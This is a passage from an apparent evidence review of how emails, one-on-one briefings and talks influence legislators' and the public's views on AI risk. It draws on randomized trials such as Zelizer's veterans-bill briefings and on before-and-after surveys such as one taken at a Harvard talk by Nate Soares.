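An increase of 34% could mean a handful of offices or hundreds, depending on how many would have responded to the background email. Schiff and Schiff's summary of their results gives only the relative increases. The table shows what these would mean at three possible starting rates:

| Offices per thousand that respond to the background email | With expert information | With a story |
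|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 40 |
| 50 | 64 | 67 |
| 100 | 128 | 134 |

In a similar trial on another subject, described below, about 32 legislators per thousand clicked a link. Schiff and Schiff also counted webinar registrations and attendance, so their starting rate may have been higher. At any of these rates, the better emails would have engaged between 8 and 34 more offices per thousand, and well over 800 per thousand would still have ignored them. The gain is small in absolute terms, but rewriting an email takes almost no effort. If a group wrote to every state legislator, the better emails would engage 60 to 75 more offices even at the lowest rate.

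The table also shows little difference between a story and expert information. If the starting rate was 100 per thousand and each kind of content went to about 2,400 offices, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 19 per thousand. The trial is therefore good evidence that neither is far better than the other, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

### Which offices responded

Some American state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Offices in the better-resourced legislatures engaged much more. This fits García Martínez's point about staff shortages. It also limits how far mass emails can close the information gap, because the offices with the least access to information are also the least likely to respond.

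Offices were also more likely to respond in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, perhaps because they had more to learn or had received fewer emails on the subject. Schiff and Schiff assigned the emails at random but could not do the same with staff or laws, and states with large professional legislatures differ from others in many ways. These patterns are therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between emails.

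### What a click leaves open

The person who clicked may have been a staffer. A staffer's click is still useful to an advocate, but it doesn't show that any legislator read the email.

Clicks also measure attention rather than belief. Schiff and Schiff did not measure persuasion or knowledge, though in their blog article they call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information" and suggest that stories help legislators "get up to speed quickly". Someone might open the story about Williams, blame the police rather than the software, and come away less worried about AI.

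None of the emails argued that AI could cause human extinction. Their examples were a wrongful arrest and a rivalry with China, and a legislator can see why either might matter without learning any new ideas. An email about superintelligence would have to explain much more in the same few lines. So the finding that ethical concerns attract as much interest as economic ones doesn't settle the dispute over whether advocates should mention extinction from the start. Two more versions of the email, about loss of control, would have tested this directly.

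The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT. Daniel Schiff had reported the main result by June 2022 in his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022). State legislators have since heard from many more people about AI. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes industry lobbyists telling them that regulation would do harm, while advocacy groups warn them about AI. Kshirsagar was announcing a forum at Princeton University where legislators and their staff could learn about AI in a neutral setting. An email about AI might do better today because more offices care about the subject, or worse because it no longer stands out. The lower response from states that already had AI laws may be a sign that it would do worse.

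### The behavioural-health emails

The click rate of 32 per thousand comes from a spring 2021 trial reported in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers emailed state legislators about child abuse, neglect and other harmful childhood experiences, which increase the risk of mental illness and addiction later in life. Their first email reached 6,509 legislators. One group received national figures, another received figures for their own state, and a third received the state figures and an estimate of what child maltreatment costs the state's public services.

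Purtle and colleagues put an invisible image in each email to track who opened it. Of the legislators who were sent the cost estimate, 22.8% opened the first email, compared with 18.5% of those sent national figures and 14.9% of those sent state figures alone. The increase over national figures came entirely from Democrats, who opened the email at a rate of 28.4% with the cost estimate and 19.3% with national figures. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4% with the cost estimate and 17.8% with national figures.

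Recipients see only the subject line before they open an email, so the mention of "economic impact" there must have produced this difference. But the three groups clicked through to the one-page policy brief at about the same rate, both then and when Purtle and colleagues emailed them again two weeks later.

In an earlier survey, state legislators, especially Republicans, said that local data and economic evidence were extremely important to them. But Republicans were less likely to open the email with state figures alone than the one with national figures. Legislators' stated preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which emails they will open.

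The partisan result is less certain than it looks from the number of legislators, because Purtle and colleagues randomized the 50 states rather than individual legislators. All legislators in a state were assigned the same version of the email so that people in one legislature would not compare different ones. Legislators in the same state also tended to behave alike, perhaps partly because they shared an email system that either blocked or allowed the tracking image. When the researchers accounted for this similarity, the estimated effect of the cost figures on opening the email stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The true effect could have been a large increase, no change, or even a decrease.

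The overall rates are more useful to people planning briefings. Out of every thousand legislators who received the first email, about 187 opened it, 32 clicked on the brief, and two or three accepted the researcher's offer of a consultation. Advocates want conversations, so the last number looks discouraging, but the offer came at the end of an email about something else. García Martínez asked parliamentarians directly for meetings and got far more of them from a much smaller pool.

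### A scientist's invitation to a climate webinar

Another trial tested whether interest leads to action. For *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues worked with Oxford Net Zero, a University of Oxford programme that invited local politicians in six countries to an April 2021 webinar on cutting carbon emissions. The invitation came from either a climate scientist who had co-written a major United Nations report or a local councillor, and 5,298 of the 21,932 officials on the mailing list opened it. Five days after the webinar, all the politicians received the same follow-up email with a link to a campaign in which local governments pledge to reach net zero emissions.

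Pereira and colleagues expected politicians to respond better to a fellow politician. They found the opposite in Europe, where the scientist's invitation raised the share who clicked on a link by 2.3 percentage points. In the United States it appeared to lower the share by 4.2 points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers suspect American officials trusted the scientist less because climate change has become a partisan issue there.

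Despite the scientist's earlier advantage in Europe, politicians across the six countries who had heard from the scientist were no more likely to click on the pledge link in the follow-up email than those who had heard from the councillor. This is weak evidence against scientists as messengers, since the two invitations differed by only a few words and a signature. Pereira and colleagues didn't expect such a small intervention to change policy, and thought individual meetings might have more effect.

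Even the outcome the researchers call "policy commitments" was only a click on a link. They had planned to count real pledges, but the organisation that hosted the pledges did not provide the dates. They had also planned to count webinar registrations and attendance, but most people who registered used another email address or had a staffer do it. The trial therefore measured attention at two points, and nobody knows whether the webinar led any town to adopt a target.

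Some invitations stressed the benefits that acting would bring over the coming decades, and others stressed the immediate economic benefits. Officials clicked on slightly fewer links when the email stressed the long term, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and came mainly from the United States. Advocates who talk about future superintelligence may face the same reluctance, but this trial suggests that it is mild.

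Pereira and colleagues also told some American and British officials how many of their constituents supported climate action. On average this made no difference. In the United States, however, it increased interest more where the reported support was higher, with each additional five points of local support for regulating carbon dioxide adding about nine percentage points to the effect on clicking. ControlAI shows British parliamentarians a national poll instead. The American result suggests that a local figure could help where support is strong, but the trial did not find this pattern among British officials.

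### From expert advice to party positions

American officials were cool towards the climate scientist. Whether they would treat an AI researcher the same way depends partly on whether AI has become a partisan issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using the history of several state laws from 2019 to 2022 and a survey that followed the email experiment.

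They invited 7,355 state legislators to take part from December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. A response rate of about 2% probably favoured legislators who were already interested in AI. Roughly 43 respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans, so only large differences between the parties mean much:

| Share of state legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
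| considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| saw more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| saw more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| saw more risk than benefit in personalised recommendations, such as those on social media | 53% | 48% |

Both parties were generally worried about AI but disagreed about remedies and about uses of AI that touched on existing disputes. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

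Both parties were also willing to listen to academics. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven sources of advice, including companies, the public and the federal government. Republicans ranked companies much higher than Democrats did, and on AI in general they ranked academics and think tanks slightly lower. But on AI's ethical and social effects, academics came second on average in both parties.

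Two Colorado laws suggest that this respect could affect votes. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing or demanded major changes, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, which passed with some Republican votes. The academics may have made the difference, but only two witnesses opposed the second bill, one of them from a company with little lobbying experience, so Republicans might have supported it anyway.

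The problem a bill addressed also mattered. In 2019 the Republican sponsor of an Idaho bill wanted developers to show that software used in bail decisions was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that the bias existed. The sponsor dropped the requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI analysed their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against making employers report applicants' race.

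Jacobson and colleagues think much of the early agreement on AI was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step and Republicans accepted them partly to avoid stronger ones. The researchers expect legislators to defer less to academics and follow their party more as AI becomes tied to issues on which the parties already have positions, as lobbyists organise and as bills become stricter.

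This is plausible, but most of their evidence comes from before the change they describe. They surveyed legislators only once, and their case studies end in 2022. Chinnu Parinandi, who studied state AI laws over a similar period, says in Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* that his study is "already dated" for that reason. Some later evidence suggests the opposite. The gap between the parties on whether government should regulate AI fell from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023 in Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials. In Congress in 2026, Republicans were on both sides of the debate over kill-switch bills.

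The study by Jacobson and colleagues is both encouraging and discouraging for people who brief legislators about loss of control. Neither party has long been identified with the problem, so a legislator can take it seriously without giving ground in an old dispute. But the usual remedies (licensing, mandatory testing or a ban) are strong government rules, which divided the two parties in the survey. A legislator may therefore accept everything a researcher tells her about the danger and still vote with her party on a bill to address it.

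## Randomised briefings of legislators and officials

The email trials end before any conversation takes place. Testing the effect of a conversation requires briefing legislators on randomly chosen subjects and then tracking how they act. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. The closest examples are two experiments on bills about military veterans, which Adam Zelizer ran in 2015 and 2016 as a doctoral student at Columbia University. Zelizer (2018) describes the first in full in *Legislating while Learning*. He does not name the state, but it is in the South, and its legislators work part-time with few staff.

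In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast transcript, he explains how he gained access to the legislature. He asked the chief of staff to the Speaker of the lower house whether he could start a caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest. The legislature already had a veterans' caucus, whose members took him on as an unpaid intern. He therefore met legislators as a caucus staffer with the Speaker's approval, an advantage few advocates have.

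### Four bills drawn from sixteen

The 2015 experiment included 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and covered 16 bills, nearly all the veterans' bills of that session. Zelizer picked four of the bills at random for each legislator, then briefed the legislator on them one-on-one for about 15 minutes, using a one-page report on each bill.

One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped once a student had taken a certain number of courses. Students training to become military officers take extra courses, so they could lose the scholarship up to two semesters before they graduated. The bill would have excluded the military courses from the count. Zelizer's report set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost, which was more than $200,000 a year. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss who supported or opposed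 them. Unlike ControlAI, he did not ask legislators to take any action.

All 76 legislators agreed to meet him. He briefed 74 in person over three weeks and one by phone. The last had double-booked, so he briefed the legislator's assistant instead. Since nobody refused, the results do not have the selection effect that makes ControlAI's figures hard to interpret.

Zelizer needed far fewer legislators than such a trial usually does because he randomised which bills each legislator was briefed on. Each legislator heard about four bills and not about the other twelve, so Zelizer could compare the same person's behaviour with and without a briefing. This gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. The method works only if a briefing on one bill doesn't change support for the others, and when he checked, he found little sign that it did.

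### One cosponsorship in twenty

Zelizer then counted which bills each legislator cosponsored:

| | No briefing on the bill | Briefing on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator–bill pairs | 912 | 304 |
| Cosponsorships | 74 | 41 |
| Share | 8.1% | 13.5% |

The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Adjusting for differences in the bills' popularity and in legislators' willingness to sign gives an estimate of 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4). The journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), reports this as a 60% increase. That is also correct, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is because so few legislators cosponsored these bills in the first place.

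In the podcast, Zelizer says he had to talk to 20 legislators to persuade one to cosponsor a bill. That is the rate for any single bill. Each meeting covered four bills, so the 76 meetings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings. An advocate with only one bill should expect closer to one in twenty, unless spending 15 minutes on a single bill works better than spending four, which the experiment didn't test.

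At the rate for the group that wasn't briefed, about 25 of the 41 cosponsorships would have happened without a briefing. No one can similarly estimate how much of ControlAI's conversion rate would have happened without its briefings.

The briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached a floor vote (5.8 points) as on bills that didn't (5.2 points). Zelizer takes this as evidence that they did more than remind legislators that the bills existed, since everyone has heard of a bill by the time it comes to the floor. I find this only mildly persuasive, because just six of the 16 bills reached a floor vote and the comparison is rough.

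One bill had a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings pointed out and the sponsor later corrected. Of the legislators who had not heard about the error, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both shares were about 16 points lower among the 20 or so who had. If these differences are real, legislators were taking in what he told them and not just being courteous to an intern. But this is only one bill, Zelizer singled it out after the fact, and the group was so small that the margin of error for each difference includes zero.

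The briefings had most effect on legislators who had often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. At an average level of past agreement, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%, while legislators who rarely agreed with the sponsor hardly responded. Zelizer could not randomise past agreement, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. It suggests that a short briefing mostly helps people who already lean towards a bill to say so in public. He points out that this can make a legislature more divided, because only the sympathetic members move.

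Zelizer says his first quick analysis showed no effect. He remembers thinking, "Eh, why would legislators listen to me? I'm just an intern," before he found a coding error. People tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, so it matters that he repeated the experiment the next year.

### What the office mates did

The repeat was also meant to test whether a briefing influences people who never attended it. In older interview studies, legislators said that cue-taking, or following the lead of colleagues, was important in 40% to 75% of their votes. But legislators choose friends who think as they do, so two friends who vote the same way may each have decided independently.

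Experiments had not settled whether legislators influence each other. One study used the lottery by which Congress assigns some offices, and found that legislators in neighbouring offices did not influence each other. Alexander Coppock looked for influence between like-minded legislators in an earlier experiment, but after correcting an error in his analysis, he concluded that the experiment was too small to detect it.

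Most legislators in the state shared a suite with one or two others. Each had a private office, but their assistants sat together and talked all day in a common room where Zelizer also had a desk. Because the bills each legislator was briefed on were chosen at random, the bills their office mates were briefed on were random too. Among legislators who had no briefing on a bill, Zelizer could therefore compare those whose office mate had one with those whose office mate did not.

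Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* combines the two years, giving more than 2,000 legislator–bill pairs. Its supplementary materials (Zelizer, 2018) report the following effects on cosponsorship in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Who had the briefing | 2015 only | Both years |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator | 4.3 (2.2) | 5.3 (1.9) |
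| The office mate | 0.0 (1.9) | 3.6 (1.7) |
| Both | 10.5 (2.9) | 12.1 (2.9) |

Over both years, the effect on an office mate was about two thirds as large as the direct effect. Zelizer put it at about 60% in the podcast and 80% in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019). The three figures differ by much less than the margin of error.

Suppose a group briefs 100 legislators on a bill, and each has one office mate who is not briefed. If a briefing raises the chance of cosponsoring by 5 percentage points for the legislator and by 60% as much for the office mate, the group can expect about five extra cosponsors among the legislators it briefed and three among their office mates. If it counted only the legislators it briefed, it would miss three of the eight. Given the standard errors in the table, however, the gain could be anywhere from two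 to nine among briefed legislators and from zero to seven among office mates.

The 60% spillover estimate deserves particular caution. Office mates did not respond at all in 2015, so the whole effect comes from 2016. After Zelizer adjusted for differences between bills and legislators, the 2016 estimate was larger for office mates (6.4 points) than for the people he had briefed (4.4 points). Hearing about a bill second-hand is unlikely to work better than hearing about it directly, so chance is the likelier explanation, and the true spillover could be much smaller than 60%.

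When both office mates had a briefing, each was about 12 percentage points more likely to cosponsor, 3 points more than the two separate effects added together. Zelizer thinks the briefing and the colleague's example reinforce each other. If he is right, a group with a limited number of meetings might do better to brief everyone in a few offices than one person in each of many. The 3-point difference is well within the margin of error, though, so I would not plan a campaign around it.

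Zelizer gave the briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session that lasted about fourteen. The legislators he met began to cosponsor more in the eighth or ninth week, but their office mates did not until the tenth or even the twelfth. The office mates seem to have waited to see what their colleagues did. Measuring the effect a week after the meetings would have missed most of it.

There is some evidence of the same habit in Congress. Christian Fong, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term, when little else was changing. He told the Niskanen Center podcast that colleagues who had cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times in a session. They had already agreed on 73% of votes. Fong estimates that all such cues together decide between 5% and 30% of roll-call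 votes. The effect was stronger across party lines than within a party, partly because members of the same party already agree more often. This was not a randomised experiment, but it studied the legislature that many advocates of AI rules most want to influence.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

In 2016 Zelizer also tested whether the speaker matters. He randomly assigned 29 legislators to a briefing from himself, as caucus staffer, and 24 to a briefing with the same information from a citizen advocate. The advocate was a disabled veteran who led a veterans' group, interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show and had once interned in the legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports the results together with those of three later experiments.

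Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on, 13.5% of the bills the advocate had covered, and 16.3% of the rest. The staffer's rate was high partly because the random draw happened to give him two especially popular bills more often than expected. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, his estimated effect fell from 10 percentage points to 4.0 (standard error 3.1), and the advocate's was −1.2 (standard error 2.1).

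Camp and colleagues conclude that the information worked when a staffer provided it and failed when the advocate did. The adjusted figures do not support this as firmly. The staffer's estimated effect in 2016 is similar to the one from 2015, but on the 2016 data alone it could easily be zero. The staffer's and advocate's effects differ by about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Zelizer urges caution because he does not know whether the advocate kept to the material. He stayed away from the advocate's meetings so that legislators would not connect the two of them.

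The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with well-paid, full-time legislators. Professional lobbyists for colleges emailed them about parts of the state budget, such as student aid, and asked them to support the spending in a tweet:

| Date | Sender | Legislators | Tweeted, with the information | Tweeted, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | A private college's lobbyist | 210 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
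| January 2017 | The same lobbyist | 206 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| March 2018 | The president of a trade association | 196 | 0% | 0% |

In the first two of these experiments, all the legislators were asked to tweet, and a randomly chosen group also got a one-page report on the programme. The trials therefore tested whether the report added anything to the request, and apparently it did not. Over the two years, legislators without the report posted 13 tweets and those with it posted eight. That is too few to say that the report put anyone off, but enough to make a large benefit unlikely. Legislators who received reports in both years were no more supportive than those who received none. In 2018 the association did not contact the comparison group, and nobody in either group tweeted.

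### Why one briefing worked and the others did not

A legislator has good reason to treat a lobbyist differently from a briefer like Zelizer. A college's lobbyist will call student aid a good idea whatever the facts are, so she learns little from his endorsement. Zelizer represented a bipartisan caucus and made no recommendations. He also told legislators about a flaw in one of the bills, which a lobbyist would have been tempted to leave out.

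Legislators' prior knowledge probably mattered too. The Southern state had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans, and it had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that the typical House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the drop fits the idea that members had lost their source of information and that Zelizer was replacing it. The Northern legislators had far more staff, and in 2018 dozens of colleges visited them separately to lobby for the same student aid, so one more email probably told them little.

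The veterans' bills were also uncontroversial. Only one of the 16 bills in 2015 received any "no" votes, and most of those that failed did so because of their cost. A legislator who hesitates over such a bill may not know what it does, and a four-minute briefing can tell her. It will do much less if she hesitates because her party or an important industry opposes the bill.

I think the difference between a meeting and an email explains more of the three Northern results than who the speaker was. Many legislators may never have read the report, although a few replied to it. A tweet is also an odd thing to ask for, since a legislator can support student aid without announcing it on request. These points don't explain the advocate's result, because the advocate spoke face to face, in the same building and about the same bills as Zelizer. If their results really differ, the speaker is the obvious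 explanation.

Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which a lobbyist took some legislative staffers to dinner and met others in the capitol. Only the dinners changed what the legislators said in public. Facts alone do not seem to have been enough in that case, which fits García Martínez's belief that it helps to accept the coffee.

### Congressional offices, Covid-19 and Brazilian mayors

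Zelizer measured a public position. Other researchers have tried to measure whether policymakers use evidence, and in one case whether they changed a policy.

American researchers developed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration to bring evidence to legislators. It asks each office what it is working on, matches the office with researchers who know the subject, and helps those researchers respond without taking sides. This is close to patient explanation, because the office chooses the topic and can ask more questions later. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the service on congressional offices that dealt with child and family policy, randomly assigning some of them to receive it. Those offices later valued research more as a way to understand an issue than the comparison offices did, and their legislators introduced more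 legislation that drew on research.

The second result is more convincing than the first, because staffers who have just had free help may feel obliged to call research valuable. But a legislator may cite research in a bill to defend a decision already made. The service also starts from an office's existing priorities, so it would not introduce a legislator to loss of control over AI unless someone in the office asked about it first.

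In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) adapted this model for email during the Covid-19 pandemic. They assigned every state legislator on a health committee to one of two groups, with 3,034 receiving research summaries and 1,016 receiving nothing. They kept the second group smaller because they thought it wrong to withhold information from more people than the statistics required. From spring 2020 to March 2021, they sent each legislator in the first group up to 75 emails, one or two a week, on subjects from mask-wearing to overdoses and domestic violence. Each email came from a researcher, who linked to a short fact sheet and offered to answer questions.

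Legislators who received the emails published 24% more social media posts that used the language of research about Covid-19. Posts with technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, rose by 67%, and posts that mentioned ideas from research rose by 28%. But posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%.

Scott and colleagues found these posts by searching for phrases such as "data shows". A legislator can use such a phrase and still get the data wrong, so the trial shows that the emails changed how legislators talked, but not that they improved legislators' understanding of the pandemic. The emails also led to few conversations. Each prompted about two real exchanges on average, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify, so even 75 emails would have produced only about 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 legislators. Still, persistent emails made a measurable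 difference even though the pandemic was already the legislators' biggest problem. That may reassure advocates who worry that a legislator has heard enough about AI from the news.

Only the Brazilian study tested whether information changed policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities in total. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs in response, giving more weight to studies with larger samples. In the second, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about reminder letters to taxpayers, a simple measure that had worked elsewhere. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Many invited mayors did not attend, so the average effect of an invitation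 was smaller.

This is the strongest result of all these trials, because sending out letters is a change in what a town does. It is also the easiest case. A reminder letter costs little, brings in money and offends hardly anyone, and the mayor can order it without a coalition. The research behind it was also clear. Under those conditions, a lack of information may be the only obstacle.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

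Like the veterans' bills, AI bills are technical, and legislators have few staff to study them. Zelizer expects smaller effects in Congress, because its members have more staff and better information. That difference may be narrower than usual on AI, since many congressional staffers had basic questions for Orpheus in 2023.

But legislators lack a different kind of information about AI risk. Everyone Zelizer briefed already thought that helping veterans was good and needed to learn only what a bill would do. A legislator who hears about loss of control has to accept that the danger exists before any bill about it makes sense. This takes several steps, which probably would not fit into four minutes or even fifteen. The trials are therefore better evidence about briefings on a specific AI bill, for legislators who are already worried, than about the first conversation with someone who is not.

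AI risk is also contested, and industry lobbyists and the president have made it more so. Zelizer expects much smaller effects on issues that legislators have thought hard about and are hearing about from their party and the public. By that reasoning, his results applied better to AI in 2023, when most staffers had no firm opinion, than they do now. A briefing given now might mostly move members who already leaned towards its position, as his did.

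Zelizer's result is also less likely to carry over to AI risk because the issue lacks a local constituency. Veterans made up between 5% and 14% of the population in the districts he studied, and legislators with more veterans in their districts cosponsored more veterans' bills. No district has a comparable group of people already harmed by superintelligence. Zelizer compares his result with two experiments by Dan Bergan of Michigan State University, in which voters contacted their state legislators about a smoking ban and an anti-bullying bill. This contact made legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, two to three times the effect of a briefing. The comparison is loose because the bills and outcomes differed, but it suggests that constituents influence legislators more than briefings do, and that a briefing without constituents behind it lacks that stronger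 influence.

It is harder to say how the size of the stakes affects whether legislators act. A legislator who thinks that everyone might die has a stronger reason to act than one who has learned about a scholarship. Yet the measures that would match such a danger cost companies a great deal, and no single legislator can adopt them the way a Brazilian mayor can adopt a letter. Sunak's position was more like the mayors' when he created his taskforce. A politician gives up almost nothing by cosponsoring a popular bill for veterans. I expect briefings to do most for AI measures that are similarly easy for politicians to support, such as incident reporting, and least for a ban.

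If the speaker matters as much as Camp and colleagues believe, campaign groups are in the advocate's position, and the same explanation might work better from a government institute or the staff of a cross-party caucus, such as the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In a third experiment in his dissertation, Zelizer had legislators discuss bills as a group, and support for those bills afterwards seemed to divide less along party lines.

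Such a caucus could also run the missing trial, but it would have to randomise legislators rather than bills, which requires large numbers of legislators. Zelizer could compare the four bills a legislator was briefed on with the other twelve because learning about a scholarship does not change anyone's mind about a tax exemption. An explanation of loss of control, if it worked, would make a legislator more favourable to a kill switch, a safety board and a licensing regime all at once, so comparing the bills she had been briefed on with the others would show no difference.

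## Surveys of people before and after they heard the arguments

The studies in this section surveyed a lecture audience, machine-learning researchers, blog readers and paid respondents, none of whom took part as policymakers. But these studies asked people directly how dangerous they thought AI was, whereas most of the trials on legislators counted clicks, posts or cosponsorships. That makes the surveys better evidence on whether hearing the case for AI risk changes what someone believes.

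### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand, including the argument that language models may be good at interpreting human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

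*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk that about 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in an anonymous questionnaire before the talk, 113 filled one in afterwards, and 89 did both. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies could carry on largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were in that answer and whether they agreed with the one-sentence CAIS statement.

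Among the 89, the average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%. The paper's summary reports a larger rise in the median probability, from 50% to 70%, because the median answer moved up one range and the paper counts each range as its midpoint. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one.

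People who knew the subject less well moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is encouraging for anyone who briefs politicians, since most politicians know little about AI risk. But the groups are small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds after hearing several new arguments might well decide they had known only "a little" before, and this alone would produce some of the pattern.

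### What else could have produced the shift

The audience was unusually worried before Soares spoke. Its average estimate of 50.5% was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, when they answered a similar question that did not ask them to assume companies would be left alone. This is a clear selection effect, since these people chose to spend an evening at a talk with that title. Even attendees with little prior knowledge started out about as worried as the rest, so they were not much like the congressional staffers Orpheus met, most of whom had no firm opinion.

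Forty people answered the first questionnaire but not the second. If the talk changed none of their estimates, the average rise across the 129 who started was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The rise would disappear only if those 40 had lowered their estimates by about 14 points on average. That is unlikely, but some may have skipped the second questionnaire because the talk annoyed them.

Others may have guessed which answer the speaker wanted. Suppose ten of the 29 people who raised their estimates moved up one range, or 20 points, mainly to be agreeable. Without them, the average rise would have been about four points. Soares also co-wrote the study, although anonymous answers reduced the pressure to please him.

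A badly worded question can make this problem much worse. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, a short text about AI risk and asked whether it had affected their concern. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned". In all, 79% said they were more concerned, and Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is easy to influence.

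People also change their answers for no particular reason. At Harvard, six people lowered their estimates after an hour of mostly alarming arguments. If those six changed their answers by chance, about six of the people who raised their estimates probably did too. That leaves 23 people, about a quarter of the 89, whom the event may have moved. A comparison group that heard a talk on something else would have shown how many people change their answers by chance.

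### Experiments with a comparison group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024. In all three, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to read five news headlines, with a few lines of text each, that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A comparison group read nothing. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, which the researchers also used, the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

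*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll by the research group AI Impacts, gives little sign that an explanation changes more minds than a headline, which gives a conclusion without the steps that lead to it. The researchers showed each respondent one short argument and asked for a probability of catastrophe before and after. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. These results are far from Wilson's 79%, though both studies showed people only a short text.

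One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did worse than most of the real arguments at raising people's estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. People who brief politicians should therefore not assume that a listener who calls an argument compelling has changed their mind. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, so the ranking of the arguments is only suggestive.

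The argument that experts are worried did worst, yet it is the one ControlAI's advisers open with. A commenter on the poll suggested that the text may have lowered respondents' estimates, because it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while respondents had started at an average of 24%. The poll did not test García Martínez's approach, which is to get attention with her list of signatories and then explain the danger. It does suggest leaving out a number that is lower than the listener's own.

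Much of the other recent research measures which messages people like. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages about AI at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes. Extinction also did worst at making people willing to act in the British trial. Neither result measures belief, because someone can find a message about her children more compelling and still believe that extinction is possible.

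*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants reacted to messages about AI risk. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face break-in, and only then turning to future catastrophe. It says this order worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups can't show how many people changed their minds, but the order is sensible. The break-in gives listeners a real case, which ControlAI did not have when it started briefing parliamentarians.

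### Experts who did not know the arguments

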